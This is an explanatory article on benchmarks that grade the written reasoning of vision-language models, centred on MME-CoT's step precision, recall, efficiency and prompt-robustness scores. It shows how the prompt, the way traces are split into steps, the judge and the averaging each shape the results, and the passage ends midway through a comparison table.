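# Benchmarks that grade the reasoning steps of vision-language models, and how their scores depend on the prompt

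## What it means to grade a model's reasoning about an image

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Someone might give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a geometry diagram and ask for an angle. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks score only the final answer, but since 2024 a smaller group has also graded the reasoning a model writes to reach it. Those grades depend on how well the model reasons, but also on how the researchers ask for the reasoning and how they mark it, so a gap between two models' grades can be hard to interpret.

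*From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual parts of a vision-language model: an encoder that turns the image into numbers, a module that fits those numbers to the language model's representation of text, and a large language model that writes the reply one fragment at a time. The language model can answer directly, or it can first write out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Writing out the reasoning helps because each fragment becomes input for the ones after it, so the model can use a number from the second sentence when it writes the fifth.

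At first, people got models to produce a chain of thought with a step-by-step prompt, which tells the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning models don't need this instruction because their developers trained them to produce a long chain of thought without being asked. A trace is the chain of thought that a benchmark receives for one question.

### Right answers from wrong steps

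Suppose a photograph shows three coffees and two teas on a café table, and a board on the wall lists coffee at €3 and tea at €2. A model is asked what the drinks cost together, and the correct answer is €13. If the model writes that there are two coffees at €2 each and three teas at €3 each, it also gets €13. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would mark this response correct, even though the model misread both counts and both prices.

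Real cases are similar. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Barrios and Jin (2026) ask LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small open model, which of three game consoles in a picture is the smallest. It correctly picks the middle one but writes that the middle one is larger than the others.

How often a model reaches a right answer through faulty reasoning depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early image-reading model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems with diagrams. On the version with the fullest text, GPT-4V gave a right answer with partly or wholly wrong reasoning for 15.3% of the problems. For text-only mathematics, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a rate of 51.8% for faulty traces with correct answers on a set of olympiad problems. Reasoning models also reach right answers this way,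 according to *MM-THEBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in their chains of thought. It also found that mistakes in reasoning affect the final answer far more than mistakes in perception do, so checking only the answer is more likely to miss a misread picture than a reasoning mistake.

The mismatch can also occur at the end of the trace, as in examples from *AutoRubric* (2025) where the reasoning leads to one conclusion and the model gives another as its final answer.

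Looking at the steps as well as the answer can help researchers decide what to fix. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that accuracy alone does little to help a researcher find what went wrong inside a solution. A wrong answer that follows one bad step in five needs a different fix from one that follows five bad steps.

A step score grades the text of a model's reasoning trace, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that models reasoning with both images and text largely ignored the visual evidence in their own chains of thought. A good trace is therefore only some evidence of good reasoning.

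### From the prompt to the score

Researchers compute a model's step score in four stages. They prompt the model for a reasoning trace, split the trace into steps, compare those steps with reference steps (the annotated steps of a worked solution), and average the results. Each stage involves a choice that has nothing to do with the model.

Benchmarks differ in how they word the prompt. *M3CoT* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used the phrase "Let's think step-by-step!" *Sci-Rho* (2026), which reports step scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among others, asks for JSON, a structured data format, containing a step-by-step solution and a concise final answer. A model that has to fill in a list of steps may well write a different reasoning trace from one that is only told to think step by step.

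The evaluator then has to split the reasoning into steps. Lee and Hockenmaier list several methods: cutting at every sentence or blank line, cutting by the grammatical roles of phrases, or having a language model split the text. Simple rules are easy to apply, but models format their text differently depending on their training, so the same rule can produce larger steps for one model than for another. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the key steps. They withheld the question, the diagram and the correct answer at this stage so that GPT-4 would not start solving the problem itself.

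To make the comparison, researchers must choose a reference solution and a judge. Choosing the reference takes care because many problems have more than one route to the answer, and a model may take a route that the annotators did not. The judge is usually a language model that decides whether steps match the reference or are correct, though some benchmarks use a numerical measure of how similar two sentences are. The judge also needs a standard, and Lee and Hockenmaier sort those in use into four: a step can be true to the input (groundedness), contain no error of inference or calculation (validity), rest on things the trace has already stated (coherence), or help towards the answer (utility). A step can meet one standard and fail another. If the problem is to add up a café bill, "The café table is round" may be true to the image but doesn't help towards the answer.

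The score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose a model finds both reference steps on one question and five of ten on another. Averaging the two questions' scores gives (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, while pooling all the steps gives 7/12, or 0.58. Some benchmarks also count the final answer. The MathVerse score is 0.7 times the share of steps that are right, plus 0.3 if the answer is right. A trace with three quarters of its steps right and a wrong answer therefore gets 0.525, while grading only the answer would give it 0.

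### Precision, recall and the length of a trace

The most common step scores borrow their names from information retrieval. Step recall is the share of reference steps that appear in the trace. Step precision is the share of steps in the trace that pass, and benchmarks differ on what passing means. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, pass any step that the judge finds correct, whereas Barrios and Jin pass only a step that matches a reference step. Step F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

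F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot make up for very poor recall with perfect precision.

The café question has five natural reference steps: there are three coffees; there are two teas; a coffee costs €3; a tea costs €2; the total is €13. A terse trace might read, "There are three coffees and two teas. The total is €13." A judge that separates the two counts finds three steps, all in the reference. A fuller trace gives both counts, both prices and the total, and adds that the table is round. With precision counted by matching, these two traces and the earlier misread trace score as follows.

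| Trace | Steps written | Reference steps found | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread, right total | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Terse | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Full | 6 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The misread trace scores lowest, as it should under step grading. The gap between the other two is a problem because it may reflect only the prompt. The same model could produce both traces from the same photograph if one prompt asked for a short explanation and the other asked for every observation. Unless the terse answer was a guess, the model had to use the prices to get to €13 both times, but it didn't write them down in the first trace. Recall can therefore rise from 0.60 to 1.00 without any improvement in the reasoning.

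The higher score has some justification, because a reader of the terse trace can't rule out a lucky guess about the prices. Jiang and colleagues defend recall partly because it guards against guessing. This is a fair reason to prefer the full trace as evidence, but a weaker reason to conclude that the model behind it reasons better, particularly if another model would have written just as much under a different prompt.

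Whether precision penalizes wordiness depends on which steps count as correct. If every true statement counts, the remark about the round table does not lower the score, and the full trace gets an F1 of 1.00. If only matches count, padding lowers the score. Five more idle remarks would bring the full trace to eleven steps and cut its precision to 0.45 and its F1 to 0.63, below that of the terse trace. The same change of prompt can therefore raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

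The score also depends on how the trace is split into steps. Splitting the terse trace at its full stops gives two steps instead of three. Under Barrios and Jin's rule that each step may match only one reference step, this lowers recall from 0.60 to 0.40, even though the wording is the same.

### How step grading reached images

Step grading began with text. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts reasoning errors into nine types and introduces 18 automatic scores to detect them. Some compare the trace only with the problem statement, and others need a reference solution. Two of the latter are close precursors of the recall and precision scores in later benchmarks. "Missing Step" finds the most similar step in the trace for each reference step, then reports the worst of those matches. "Redundancy" makes the same comparison in the other direction. One badly matched step therefore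 determines the whole score, whereas later benchmarks report the share of steps that match. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) still uses ROSCOE to grade traces.

Two 2024 benchmarks combined written reasoning steps with images. One of them, M3CoT, has 11,459 questions in science, mathematics and commonsense, chosen so that a solver must go back to the image more than once. (The medical benchmark *M3CoTBench* (2026) is a separate work.) Its worked solutions average 10.9 steps, against 2.5 in ScienceQA, the older set from which many of its questions come. M3CoT nevertheless ranked models by their answers, with GPT-4V at 62.6% and people at 91.2%. Its method of splitting solutions into steps and its side analysis of reasoning quality both come from ROSCOE. Models have since improved a good deal. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) reports about 82% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, though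 only on M3CoT's social topics.

MathVerse went further and included the steps in its main score. It has no reference steps, because Zhang and colleagues thought a rigid template would be unfair to models that solved problems in other ways. Instead, GPT-4V is given the question, diagram and correct answer, and marks each extracted step right or wrong. Including the steps separated two open models, G-LLaVA and InternLM-XComposer2, that had almost the same answer accuracy (16.6% and 16.5%). With the steps included, they scored 15.7 and 25.9. This kind of score resembles precision without recall, so it doesn't penalize a model for leaving steps out.

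*MiCEval* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024) also does without a reference chain, which takes a lot of work to write. The paper points out that text-only metrics cannot check a statement such as which way a magnet's poles face, so it separates steps that describe the image from steps that reason. A judge rates descriptions for correctness and relevance, and reasoning for correctness, relevance and whether it adds anything new. MiCEval combines the ratings with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and then takes a root. Three perfect steps and one step rated zero therefore give a score of zero, while an ordinary average would give 0.75.

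To test the method, Zhou and colleagues had people annotate 903 model answers containing 2,889 steps. The method's scores agreed modestly with the annotations. On Somers' D, a measure of how well two orderings agree, where 0 means no association and 1 means complete agreement, the best version reached 0.284 with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o judging step by step without the MiCEval criteria reached 0.257, so most of that agreement did not come from the criteria. When GPT-4o had to pick the best of several answers to a question, the criteria raised its accuracy from 77.1% to 81.4%, or three more correct picks out of 70 questions.

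Some researchers still grade reasoning without references. For instance, *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses judges to check whether each perception step is faithful to the image. Jiang and colleagues instead used reference solutions in MME-CoT. They argued that many visual questions are too hard for the judge itself, and that it makes little sense for a judge to grade another model's reasoning on such questions without a worked solution.

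## How MME-CoT scores a model's reasoning steps

MME-CoT has 1,130 questions. Of these, 837 are reasoning questions, each with at least one reference solution. The other 293 are perception questions, which a model can answer mainly by looking at the image. They have no reference steps, and MME-CoT uses them to check whether writing out the reasoning changes a model's answers.

Jiang and colleagues took the questions from 15 existing sets, including MathVerse and a collection of olympiad problems. Mathematics and science account for 55% of the reasoning questions. The rest are logic puzzles and questions about text and charts, everyday scenes, and space and time. To test reasoning more than knowledge, the team tried to exclude questions that need specialist theorems or facts, but some got through. The first question in *MME CoT VLMEvalKit*, a public copy of the data, asks which of several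 organic compounds has the greatest degree of enolization, which few people could answer without a chemistry course.

To separate reasoning questions from perception questions, the researchers had two models answer them with and without step-by-step reasoning. If reasoning helped in a subcategory, they took this as a sign that the subcategory required it, and annotators then classified each question. The boundary can look arbitrary, since a question about how many yellow cars appear in a set of six pictures counts as reasoning.

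### Writing the reference solutions

OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the solutions. The researchers gave it each question with the correct answer because this made its explanations more accurate. Annotators then used the draft to list the steps a solver must take, working out a solution themselves if the draft was poor. They cut each step down to its core, so a passage about a diagram might become "GH is equal to 12". If a problem had several solutions, they had to write out all of them.

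This produced 3,865 reference steps, or about 4.6 per reasoning question. MME-CoT calls them key steps, and they include 2,667 conclusions and 1,198 observations about the image. Annotators also checked and corrected a separate set of longer image descriptions.

It is hard to decide which steps a solver "must" take, and even harder to decide which of them it must write down. The reference steps for the enolization question include that compound C is an ester and that compound E is a diketone, but a chemist might well choose the right compound without writing down either fact. Listing every method helps a model that solves the problem another way, but not one that follows the annotated method without writing down every step.

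MME-CoT always counts the final answer as a reference step. This weakens recall as a safeguard against guessing, especially when the solution is short. One logic puzzle in *MME CoT VLMEvalKit* shows a grid of shapes with an empty cell and eight options. Its only two reference steps are which shapes belong in the cell and that the answer is A. A model that guessed at random and wrote nothing else would get a recall of 0.5 one time in eight.

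### How the judge reads a trace

Every model received the same prompt, which told it to work through the question in steps, to "include all your intermediate reasoning process", and to finish with its answer. The evaluation code from Jiang and colleagues uses the traces from this one run to compute precision, recall, and two efficiency scores.

GPT-4o is the judge for all of these. For recall, it goes through the reference steps in order and decides whether each one appears in the trace. If a question has several reference solutions, the score comes from the one that fits best:

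recall = the highest value, over all reference solutions, of (steps of that solution found in the trace / all steps of that solution)

If a trace contains three of the four steps in one solution and three of the six in another, its recall is 3/4. The second solution does not affect the recall score.

Under the judge's instructions for recall, a reference step counts as matched only if its content exactly matches something in the trace or follows directly from it. Every detail must match, including specific values.

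For precision, GPT-4o first rewrites the trace as a list of steps with one conclusion each. It labels each step as an image observation, a logical inference or background information, such as a general theorem or a restatement of the question. Background steps then drop out:

precision = correct image and inference steps / all image and inference steps

A step passes if it matches a reference step or counts as "reasonable". A reasonable step has valid logic, doesn't contradict the reference solution, and reaches a conclusion that supports the correct answer or is neutral towards it. True remarks and sound calculations can therefore pass even when the solution doesn't need them.

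One of the paper's examples has a square with sides of 22 and a smaller square placed along one edge, leaving a gap of 5 at each end. The task is to find the area of a hexagon that contains both squares and two triangles. The smaller square has sides of 12, so the area is 484 + 144 + 30 + 30 = 688. The model under test finds the 12 and the 144, but then gets the triangles wrong and gives 216 as the total. It finds two of the six reference steps, for a recall of 0.33. The judge splits the trace into six steps, drops one as background and passes two of the remaining five, for a precision of 0.40.

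The judge can list at most 40 steps. It must include the step with the final answer and merge highly repetitive passages, but it has no instructions for choosing which other steps to keep if there are more than 40. For a very long trace, precision may therefore depend on which steps the judge selects.

A more serious limitation is that the instructions list only text as input (the problem, the trace, the correct answer and the annotations), not the image. The judge has to check a model's description of the image against the annotations, and may have no basis for rejecting a false detail that they don't mention.

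Precision can stay high even when a model misreads a detail that the annotations cover. One question shows two dishes and asks which is healthier. The reference steps describe the first as resembling a fruit and nut salad and the second as resembling fried or roasted chicken. QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, describes the second dish as a plate of roasted potatoes, yet Jiang and colleagues report a precision of 5/5 for its trace. GPT-4o describes the first dish as seafood with tomatoes, and several of its later steps depend on this, yet its precision is 9/11. Both models choose the correct dish. Researchers grade reasoning steps largely to catch correct answers based on misread pictures, but the precision scores mostly failed to reflect the misreadings in this example.

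### Three traces for one geometry problem

Jiang and colleagues also print the traces of three models for a single problem about similar triangles. The diagram shows two right triangles, ABC and DEF, with marks for another pair of equal angles. AB is 45, BC is 15 and EF is 3, and the question asks for the length of DE. Because the triangles are similar, DE/45 = 3/15, so DE is 9, which is choice D. The annotators wrote five reference steps:

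1. The diagram has two triangles, with AB = 45, CB = 15, FE = 3 and DE unknown.
2. Triangle ABC is similar to triangle DEF.
3. AB/DE = BC/FE.
4. DE is 9, which is choice D.
5. The correct answer is D.

All three models choose D.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8/8 | 5/5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 11/11 | 5/5 | 1.00 |
| QVQ-72B | 18/19 | 4/5 | 0.87 |

Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, sets up the ratio, substitutes the three lengths and solves for DE. QVQ writes far more than either of the other two models and scores lowest. It misses one reference step, the second, which states that triangle ABC is similar to triangle DEF.

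This is odd, because QVQ's whole solution rests on that similarity. The mismatch is probably in the label. QVQ repeatedly calls the smaller triangle "ADE" instead of "DEF", so its trace says that ADE is similar to ABC, and the judge has to match every detail. The paper doesn't give the judge's reason, so this is a guess, but I can't find another explanation in the trace.

The mark is defensible, because the diagram has no triangle ADE and QVQ writes several sentences about whether the two triangles share the corner A, which they don't. But QVQ also lists D, E and F as the corners of the smaller triangle, pairs DE with AB and EF with BC, and gets the right ratio. A teacher would probably treat this as a labelling slip. Under MME-CoT, QVQ loses credit for one reference step in five, the same as if it had left out the similarity altogether.

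The judge also seems to have treated the label differently when scoring precision. Four of QVQ's 19 scored steps mention triangle ADE in their conclusions, and only one of the 19 failed, so at least three of those four passed. The same mistake can therefore lower recall while barely affecting precision.

QVQ's extra writing barely lowered its precision either. It calculates that AC is 30√2, which is true but unnecessary. The judge's list of logical inferences also includes "perhaps I need to find another way", which doesn't really make a claim that could be wrong. A long trace can contain many steps like these, and each one judged correct reduces the effect of a real error on precision.

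### Relevance and reflection

MME-CoT measures unnecessary writing separately, with a score called the relevance rate. GPT-4o splits the trace into steps again and decides whether each one is relevant to solving the question. The instructions are generous: a step can be wrong, repeat an earlier step or restate the question and still count. If r is the share of relevant steps, the published score is

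relevance rate = (r − α) / (1 − α), with α = 0.8

The rescaling divides by 0.2, which multiplies every difference between models' scores by five. On a question about how many puppies in two pictures are sticking out their tongues, Qwen2-VL-7B has 6 relevant steps out of 6, QVQ has 9 out of 11, and GPT-4o, which also mentions the colours behind the puppies, has 6 out of 8. The raw shares are 1.00, 0.82 and 0.75, and they become 1.00, 0.09 and −0.25 after rescaling.

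Jiang and colleagues say they rescale the scores to make the differences between models larger, but this makes the results easy to misread. Without the rescaling, about 3% of QVQ's steps are irrelevant, though its reported overall relevance rate of 83.7 could be taken to mean that 16% are. Undoing the rescaling also shrinks GPT-4o's lead over QVQ from 8.3 points to 1.7. Most of QVQ's irrelevant steps are descriptions of the image. About 7% of its descriptions are irrelevant, compared with 1% of its inferences.

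The other efficiency score, reflection quality, applies to models that review their own reasoning. GPT-4o identifies these reflections by finding passages that begin with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The score is the percentage of reflections that are valid, meaning they correctly identify an earlier mistake or confirm an earlier conclusion in a new way. QVQ scores 61.7 and Virgo-72B, another open reasoning model, scores 60.6. Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 72.2.

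MME-CoT's overall efficiency score is the average of relevance and reflection quality. Models that don't reflect automatically get 100 for reflection quality. This accounts for the whole efficiency gap between GPT-4o (96.0) and Kimi (82.2), whose relevance rates are almost identical (92.0 and 92.2). Separately, QVQ's published average of 67.9 doesn't match the mean of its two component scores, which is 72.7.

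The researchers examined 200 of QVQ's outputs and sorted the failed reflections into four types. In 76.0% of them, QVQ had reached a wrong conclusion, reconsidered it and was still wrong. In another 17.3%, it raised an idea and then dropped it, as when it proposed a theorem about binomial coefficients but gave up because applying it looked complicated. Repetition made up 4.9%. In the remaining 1.8%, reflection replaced a correct conclusion with a wrong one. In one case, QVQ found the correct angle of 105° and then went back to 140°.

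These are shares of the failed reflections only. If the 200 outputs are typical and about 38% of QVQ's reflections fail, then fewer than 1% of all its reflections make a correct conclusion wrong, while about 29% reconsider a wrong conclusion and still end up wrong.

### The results from early 2025

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones Jiang and colleagues tested, so their results are mainly useful for seeing how the scores behave. The table gives percentages. The last column is the share of reasoning questions each model answered correctly under the step-by-step prompt.

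| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 64.2 | 92.0 | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 85.4 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| QVQ-72B | 62.0 | 80.2 | 50.5 | 41.0 |
| Virgo-72B | 60.8 | 79.5 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 56.2 | 77.3 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.1 | 61.6 | 32.0 | 26.0 |

The project's leaderboard, *Benchmarking Chain-of-Thought in Large Multimodal Models for Reasoning Quality, Robustness, and Efficiency*, ranks Kimi first, but Kimi's 0.2-point lead over GPT-4o in F1 means very little. The researchers had limited access to Kimi and tested it on only 150 questions, 115 of them reasoning questions. If its recall on one of those 115 fell from 1 to 0, its average recall would drop by about 0.9 points and its F1 would fall below GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also scored on the full set, so the two scores come from different sets of questions. Kimi's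 6.6-point lead in precision is more substantial.

Comparing QVQ with Qwen2-VL-72B is more informative, because QVQ's developers built it by training Qwen2-VL-72B further on reasoning. QVQ's F1 is 5.8 points higher, which Jiang and colleagues take as evidence that reflection improves the quality of reasoning. They point out that its precision rose even though it writes longer traces. Their argument is reasonable, but recall rose more than twice as much as precision (6.3 points against 2.9), and recall benefits most directly from longer traces. The share of correct answers rose by only 2.4 points. Some of the F1 gain may therefore come from the longer traces.

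Models with similar overall scores can also differ widely on individual subjects. GPT-4o and QVQ are two points apart overall, but on logic puzzles QVQ has an F1 of 44.6 and GPT-4o has 27.2. GPT-4o makes up for this on the other subjects, leading by about 8 points on space and time and 6 on science.

### Why recall and accuracy disagree

Of the three models that Jiang and colleagues single out, GPT-4o has the highest recall, followed by QVQ and then Virgo. Virgo answers the most questions correctly, followed by QVQ and then GPT-4o. They conclude that models with long reasoning traces sometimes reach the right answer while skipping intermediate steps.

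They may be right, but the average scores don't prove it. Recall covers every reasoning question, including those a model gets wrong. A model that finds four of five reference steps and then makes an arithmetic mistake has high recall and a wrong answer. If GPT-4o did this more often than Virgo, it could rank higher on recall and lower on accuracy even if neither model skipped a step. Comparing recall only on questions that both models answered correctly would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

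The differences are also small. Virgo leads GPT-4o in correct answers by 1.2 points, or about ten questions out of 837. More than half of the reasoning questions are multiple choice, so a few lucky guesses could account for a good part of that lead.

The matching could also favour GPT-4o, which drafted the solutions that annotators turned into reference steps and also checks whether a trace contains those steps. Its traces may well divide a problem up and name things in the same way as the reference steps. QVQ's "triangle ADE" shows that a model can use a step and still get no credit for it. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o had an advantage, but that explanation is at least as plausible as QVQ and Virgo skipping steps, given how long their traces are.

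### What asking for all the reasoning does to recall

The same solution can get very different recall scores depending on how much of it the model writes down, as in the café bill example. MME-CoT's strict matching increases this effect. For example, a model could solve the triangle problem correctly but report its work in three different ways.

If the model writes only "DE is 9, so the answer is D", it matches the last two reference steps and has a recall of 0.40. If it writes "The triangles are similar, so DE = 45 × 3/15 = 9, which is D", a strict judge might reject the similarity step because the reply doesn't name the triangles, and the ratio step because it doesn't name the sides, which leaves recall at 0.40. A more lenient judge might accept both steps, for a recall of 0.80. Recall reaches 1.00 only if the model also lists the labelled lengths from the diagram. Precision is 1.00 in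 every case, so F1 ranges from 0.57 to 1.00 for the same solution.

By a rough calculation, a model that answered all 837 reasoning questions correctly but wrote only the answers would have a recall of about 0.22, because there are 4.6 reference steps per question on average and only one is the answer. Even with perfect precision, its F1 would be about 0.36, lower than the 0.42 scored by Qwen2-VL-7B, which got 26% of the questions right. Its F1 would be higher if many solutions count the answer twice, as the triangle solution does. If they all did, it would be about 0.60, still below GPT-4o's.

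The prompt makes recall much fairer than it would be if models were only asked for a short explanation. Every model gets the same explicit request, so a model that leaves out steps has failed to do what the researchers asked. But models can reasonably differ over what "all" includes. One might copy every length from the diagram, while another might treat the lengths as part of the question and start with the ratio. The second model would lose recall because it understood the request differently.

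The scoring also makes it safer to write too much than too little, because any penalty for irrelevant steps goes into the relevance rate, which isn't part of F1. A model that responds to the prompt by describing everything it sees will therefore tend to get a higher F1, as long as it doesn't make many mistakes.

A reasoning model such as QVQ may write a long trace whatever the prompt says, while an ordinary model may depend much more on being asked for one. Jiang and colleagues used the same step-by-step prompt for all their precision and recall scores, so their results can't show how much different wording would change the gaps between models.

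## Direct answers against step-by-step answers

Asking a model to write out its steps can change its final answer, sometimes for the worse. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues ran MME-CoT a second time with a direct prompt: "Please directly provide the final answer without any other output." They compared the two runs on final answers alone, using GPT-4o mini to extract and check them.

The comparison gives two scores, both in percentage points:

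stability = accuracy on perception questions with the step-by-step prompt − accuracy on the same questions with the direct prompt

efficacy = the same difference on reasoning questions

A model that gets 70% of the perception questions right with the direct prompt and 65% with the step-by-step prompt has a stability of −5. Jiang and colleagues argue that a good chain of thought should help with reasoning without harming perception, because developers don't know in advance what people will ask, so they need an instruction they can use for every question.

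The table covers the nine models, out of 14, that followed the direct prompt. Some differences are 0.1 off because of rounding.

| Model | Perception, direct | Perception, step by step | Stability | Reasoning, direct | Reasoning, step by step | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 71.0 | −1.0 | 35.5 | 40.6 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 75.4 | 68.9 | −6.5 | 36.2 | 38.6 | +2.4 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 70.3 | 68.3 | −2.0 | 35.6 | 38.0 | +2.4 |
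| InternVL2.5-8B | 64.2 | 57.3 | −6.8 | 29.4 | 30.3 | +0.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 62.1 | 62.5 | +0.3 | 27.9 | 28.8 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 60.8 | 61.1 | +0.3 | 28.2 | 27.6 | −0.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 64.2 | 59.4 | −4.8 | 28.3 | 26.2 | −2.2 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 49.8 | 46.1 | −3.8 | 19.4 | 16.4 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.1 | 60.1 | −3.1 | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 |

Seven of the nine models scored lower on perception questions when they wrote out their steps, and the average change was −3.0 points. InternVL2.5-8B lost the most, 6.8 points. On reasoning questions, GPT-4o gained 5.1 points, or about 43 questions, but Qwen2-VL-7B lost nearly as many. The average change on reasoning was +0.1 points, so step-by-step prompting did not help these models overall, even on the questions it was meant for.

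Jiang and colleagues note that larger models tend to benefit more from answering step by step. Efficacy rises with size in all three model families where they tested a small and a large version. This may be because small models make more mistakes in their steps and carry them into their answers.

### A ranking that changes with the prompt

The ranking of Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o depends on the prompt. With the direct prompt, Qwen2-VL-72B scores higher on both perception (75.4 to 72.0) and reasoning (36.2 to 35.5). With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scores higher on both perception (71.0 to 68.9) and reasoning (40.6 to 38.6).

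The gaps are small, though, and the benchmark has a limited number of questions. If we treat the 293 perception questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 293), or 2.6 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. For an accuracy of 38% on the 837 reasoning questions, the margin is about 3.3 points.

Those margins apply to one accuracy figure. When two runs use the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between them depends on how often they disagree:

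standard error of the difference ≈ √(d / n)

Here n is the number of questions and d is the share of them that only one of the two runs gets right. Jiang and colleagues publish only the averages, so any value of d is a guess. If d is 0.2, the 95% margin is about 5.1 points on perception and 3.0 on reasoning.

None of the leads that Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o have over each other passes this test. The largest, 3.4 points on perception, would count as more than noise only if the two models disagreed on fewer than 9% of the questions, which is unlikely for two unrelated models that each get roughly a quarter of them wrong. The most reasonable reading is that the models are roughly tied under both prompts. It is also unclear whether the prompt affects them differently. The gap between them changes between prompts by 5.5 points on perception and 2.7 on reasoning, but comparing two differences widens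 the margins of error, to about 7 and 4 points.

Only a few of the changes within a single model are large enough to stand out:

- On perception, the losses of InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-72B exceed the margin.
- On reasoning, GPT-4o's gain and Qwen2-VL-7B's loss exceed it, and LLaVA-OV-7B's loss is right on the line.

The table has 18 such changes, so about one would cross the margin by chance if the prompt made no difference at all.

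A less prominent reversal in the same table is better supported. With the direct prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B scores slightly higher than InternVL2.5-8B on reasoning, 30.8 to 29.4. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B is 4.3 points behind, more than the margin, and falls from fourth to eighth of the nine models. This pair is the most striking of the 36 possible, so luck may have exaggerated the reversal.

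MME-CoT takes all its step scores from the step-by-step run, so it grades Qwen2-VL-7B under the prompt that gives the model's worse answers. Readers can't tell from the F1 score that the model does better when it answers directly.

### Models that ignored the direct prompt

The other five models were Mulberry, LLaVA-CoT, Virgo, QVQ and Kimi k1.5. Jiang and colleagues found that these models kept writing long explanations after being told to give only the answer, and marked the models' robustness results as unreliable.

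The scores can be misleading. Mulberry, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has the highest average of all 14 models, with a stability of +4.4 and an efficacy of +2.6. But the direct prompt often made it write nonsense, probably because it had seen few such instructions in training. Its step-by-step answers look good only because its direct answers were so poor. A developer could raise both scores by making a model worse at following the direct prompt.

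QVQ and Virgo mostly wrote a long chain of thought under both prompts, yet QVQ's stability is −3.1 and Virgo's efficacy is −2.9. If the reasoning in both runs is much the same, differences of about 3 points can appear without a switch from direct to step-by-step answers. Changes of that size in the nine models that did follow the prompt may therefore not come from the switch either.

Kimi k1.5's stability of +2.9 reflects a difference of one question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on only 35 perception questions, and it got 23 right with the step-by-step prompt and 22 with the direct one. Its efficacy is zero because it got 46 of 115 reasoning questions right with each prompt.

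The same problem affects comparisons between models. Virgo has the highest "direct" accuracy on reasoning, at 44.7, compared with 36.2 for Qwen2-VL-72B. But Virgo reasoned before answering and Qwen2-VL-72B did not, so this isn't a comparison of direct answers.

The problem is more common with newer models. A Wharton report compared the instruction to "think step by step" with a direct prompt that ruled out "any explanation or thinking", using 198 difficult science questions without images. According to the findings quoted in *the decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting*, a forum post, many recent models do some step-by-step reasoning without being asked, and asking them for it makes little difference. For those models, stability and efficacy would be close to zero whether or not the reasoning is useful.

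### Sorting the questions with the effect being measured

Another problem with the design is that MME-CoT used the same comparison of prompts to make its first split between perception and reasoning questions, which annotators then reviewed. If answering step by step didn't help GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B on a subcategory, Jiang and colleagues took it to be either about perception or too hard for the models to reason through.

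This sorting is partly circular, because grouping questions by whether steps help tends to make steps look helpful in one group and harmful in the other. Some of the differences in the first pass will also have been due to chance, and their effect can carry over if the benchmark uses the same questions. This probably raises efficacy and lowers stability, especially for the two models used to sort the questions.

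Part of GPT-4o's 5.1-point gain may come from the choice of question types on which it had already improved. In the first pass, answering step by step raised its accuracy from 7% to 25% on olympiad mathematics and from 50% to 75% on counting objects across several images.

The human review must have limited the effect, because the two models often disagreed. Answering step by step lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on the same olympiad mathematics from 7% to 5%, though those are clearly not perception questions. On finding matching images, it lowered GPT-4o's score by 7 points and raised Qwen2-VL-7B's by 8. Qwen2-VL-7B also had the worst efficacy of the nine models, so the first pass clearly didn't guarantee a gain. It is hard to say how much bias remains without knowing how many questions the annotators moved.

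A fairer test would fix the categories before anyone looks at the effect of the prompt.

### Twelve tasks sorted in advance

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It covers six perception tasks and six reasoning tasks, chosen by what a model has to do in each. Its 3,400 questions come from existing benchmarks, some of which MME-CoT also uses. Fourteen models without special reasoning training answered every question twice, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a prompt to think first "as an internal monologue".

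These are the average changes they highlight from direct to step-by-step answers:

| Task | Type | Questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Perception | 200 | −4.8 |
| Locating an object in the image | Perception | 300 | −4.6 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | Perception | 200 | −3.3 |
| Science | Reasoning | 200 | +2.9 |
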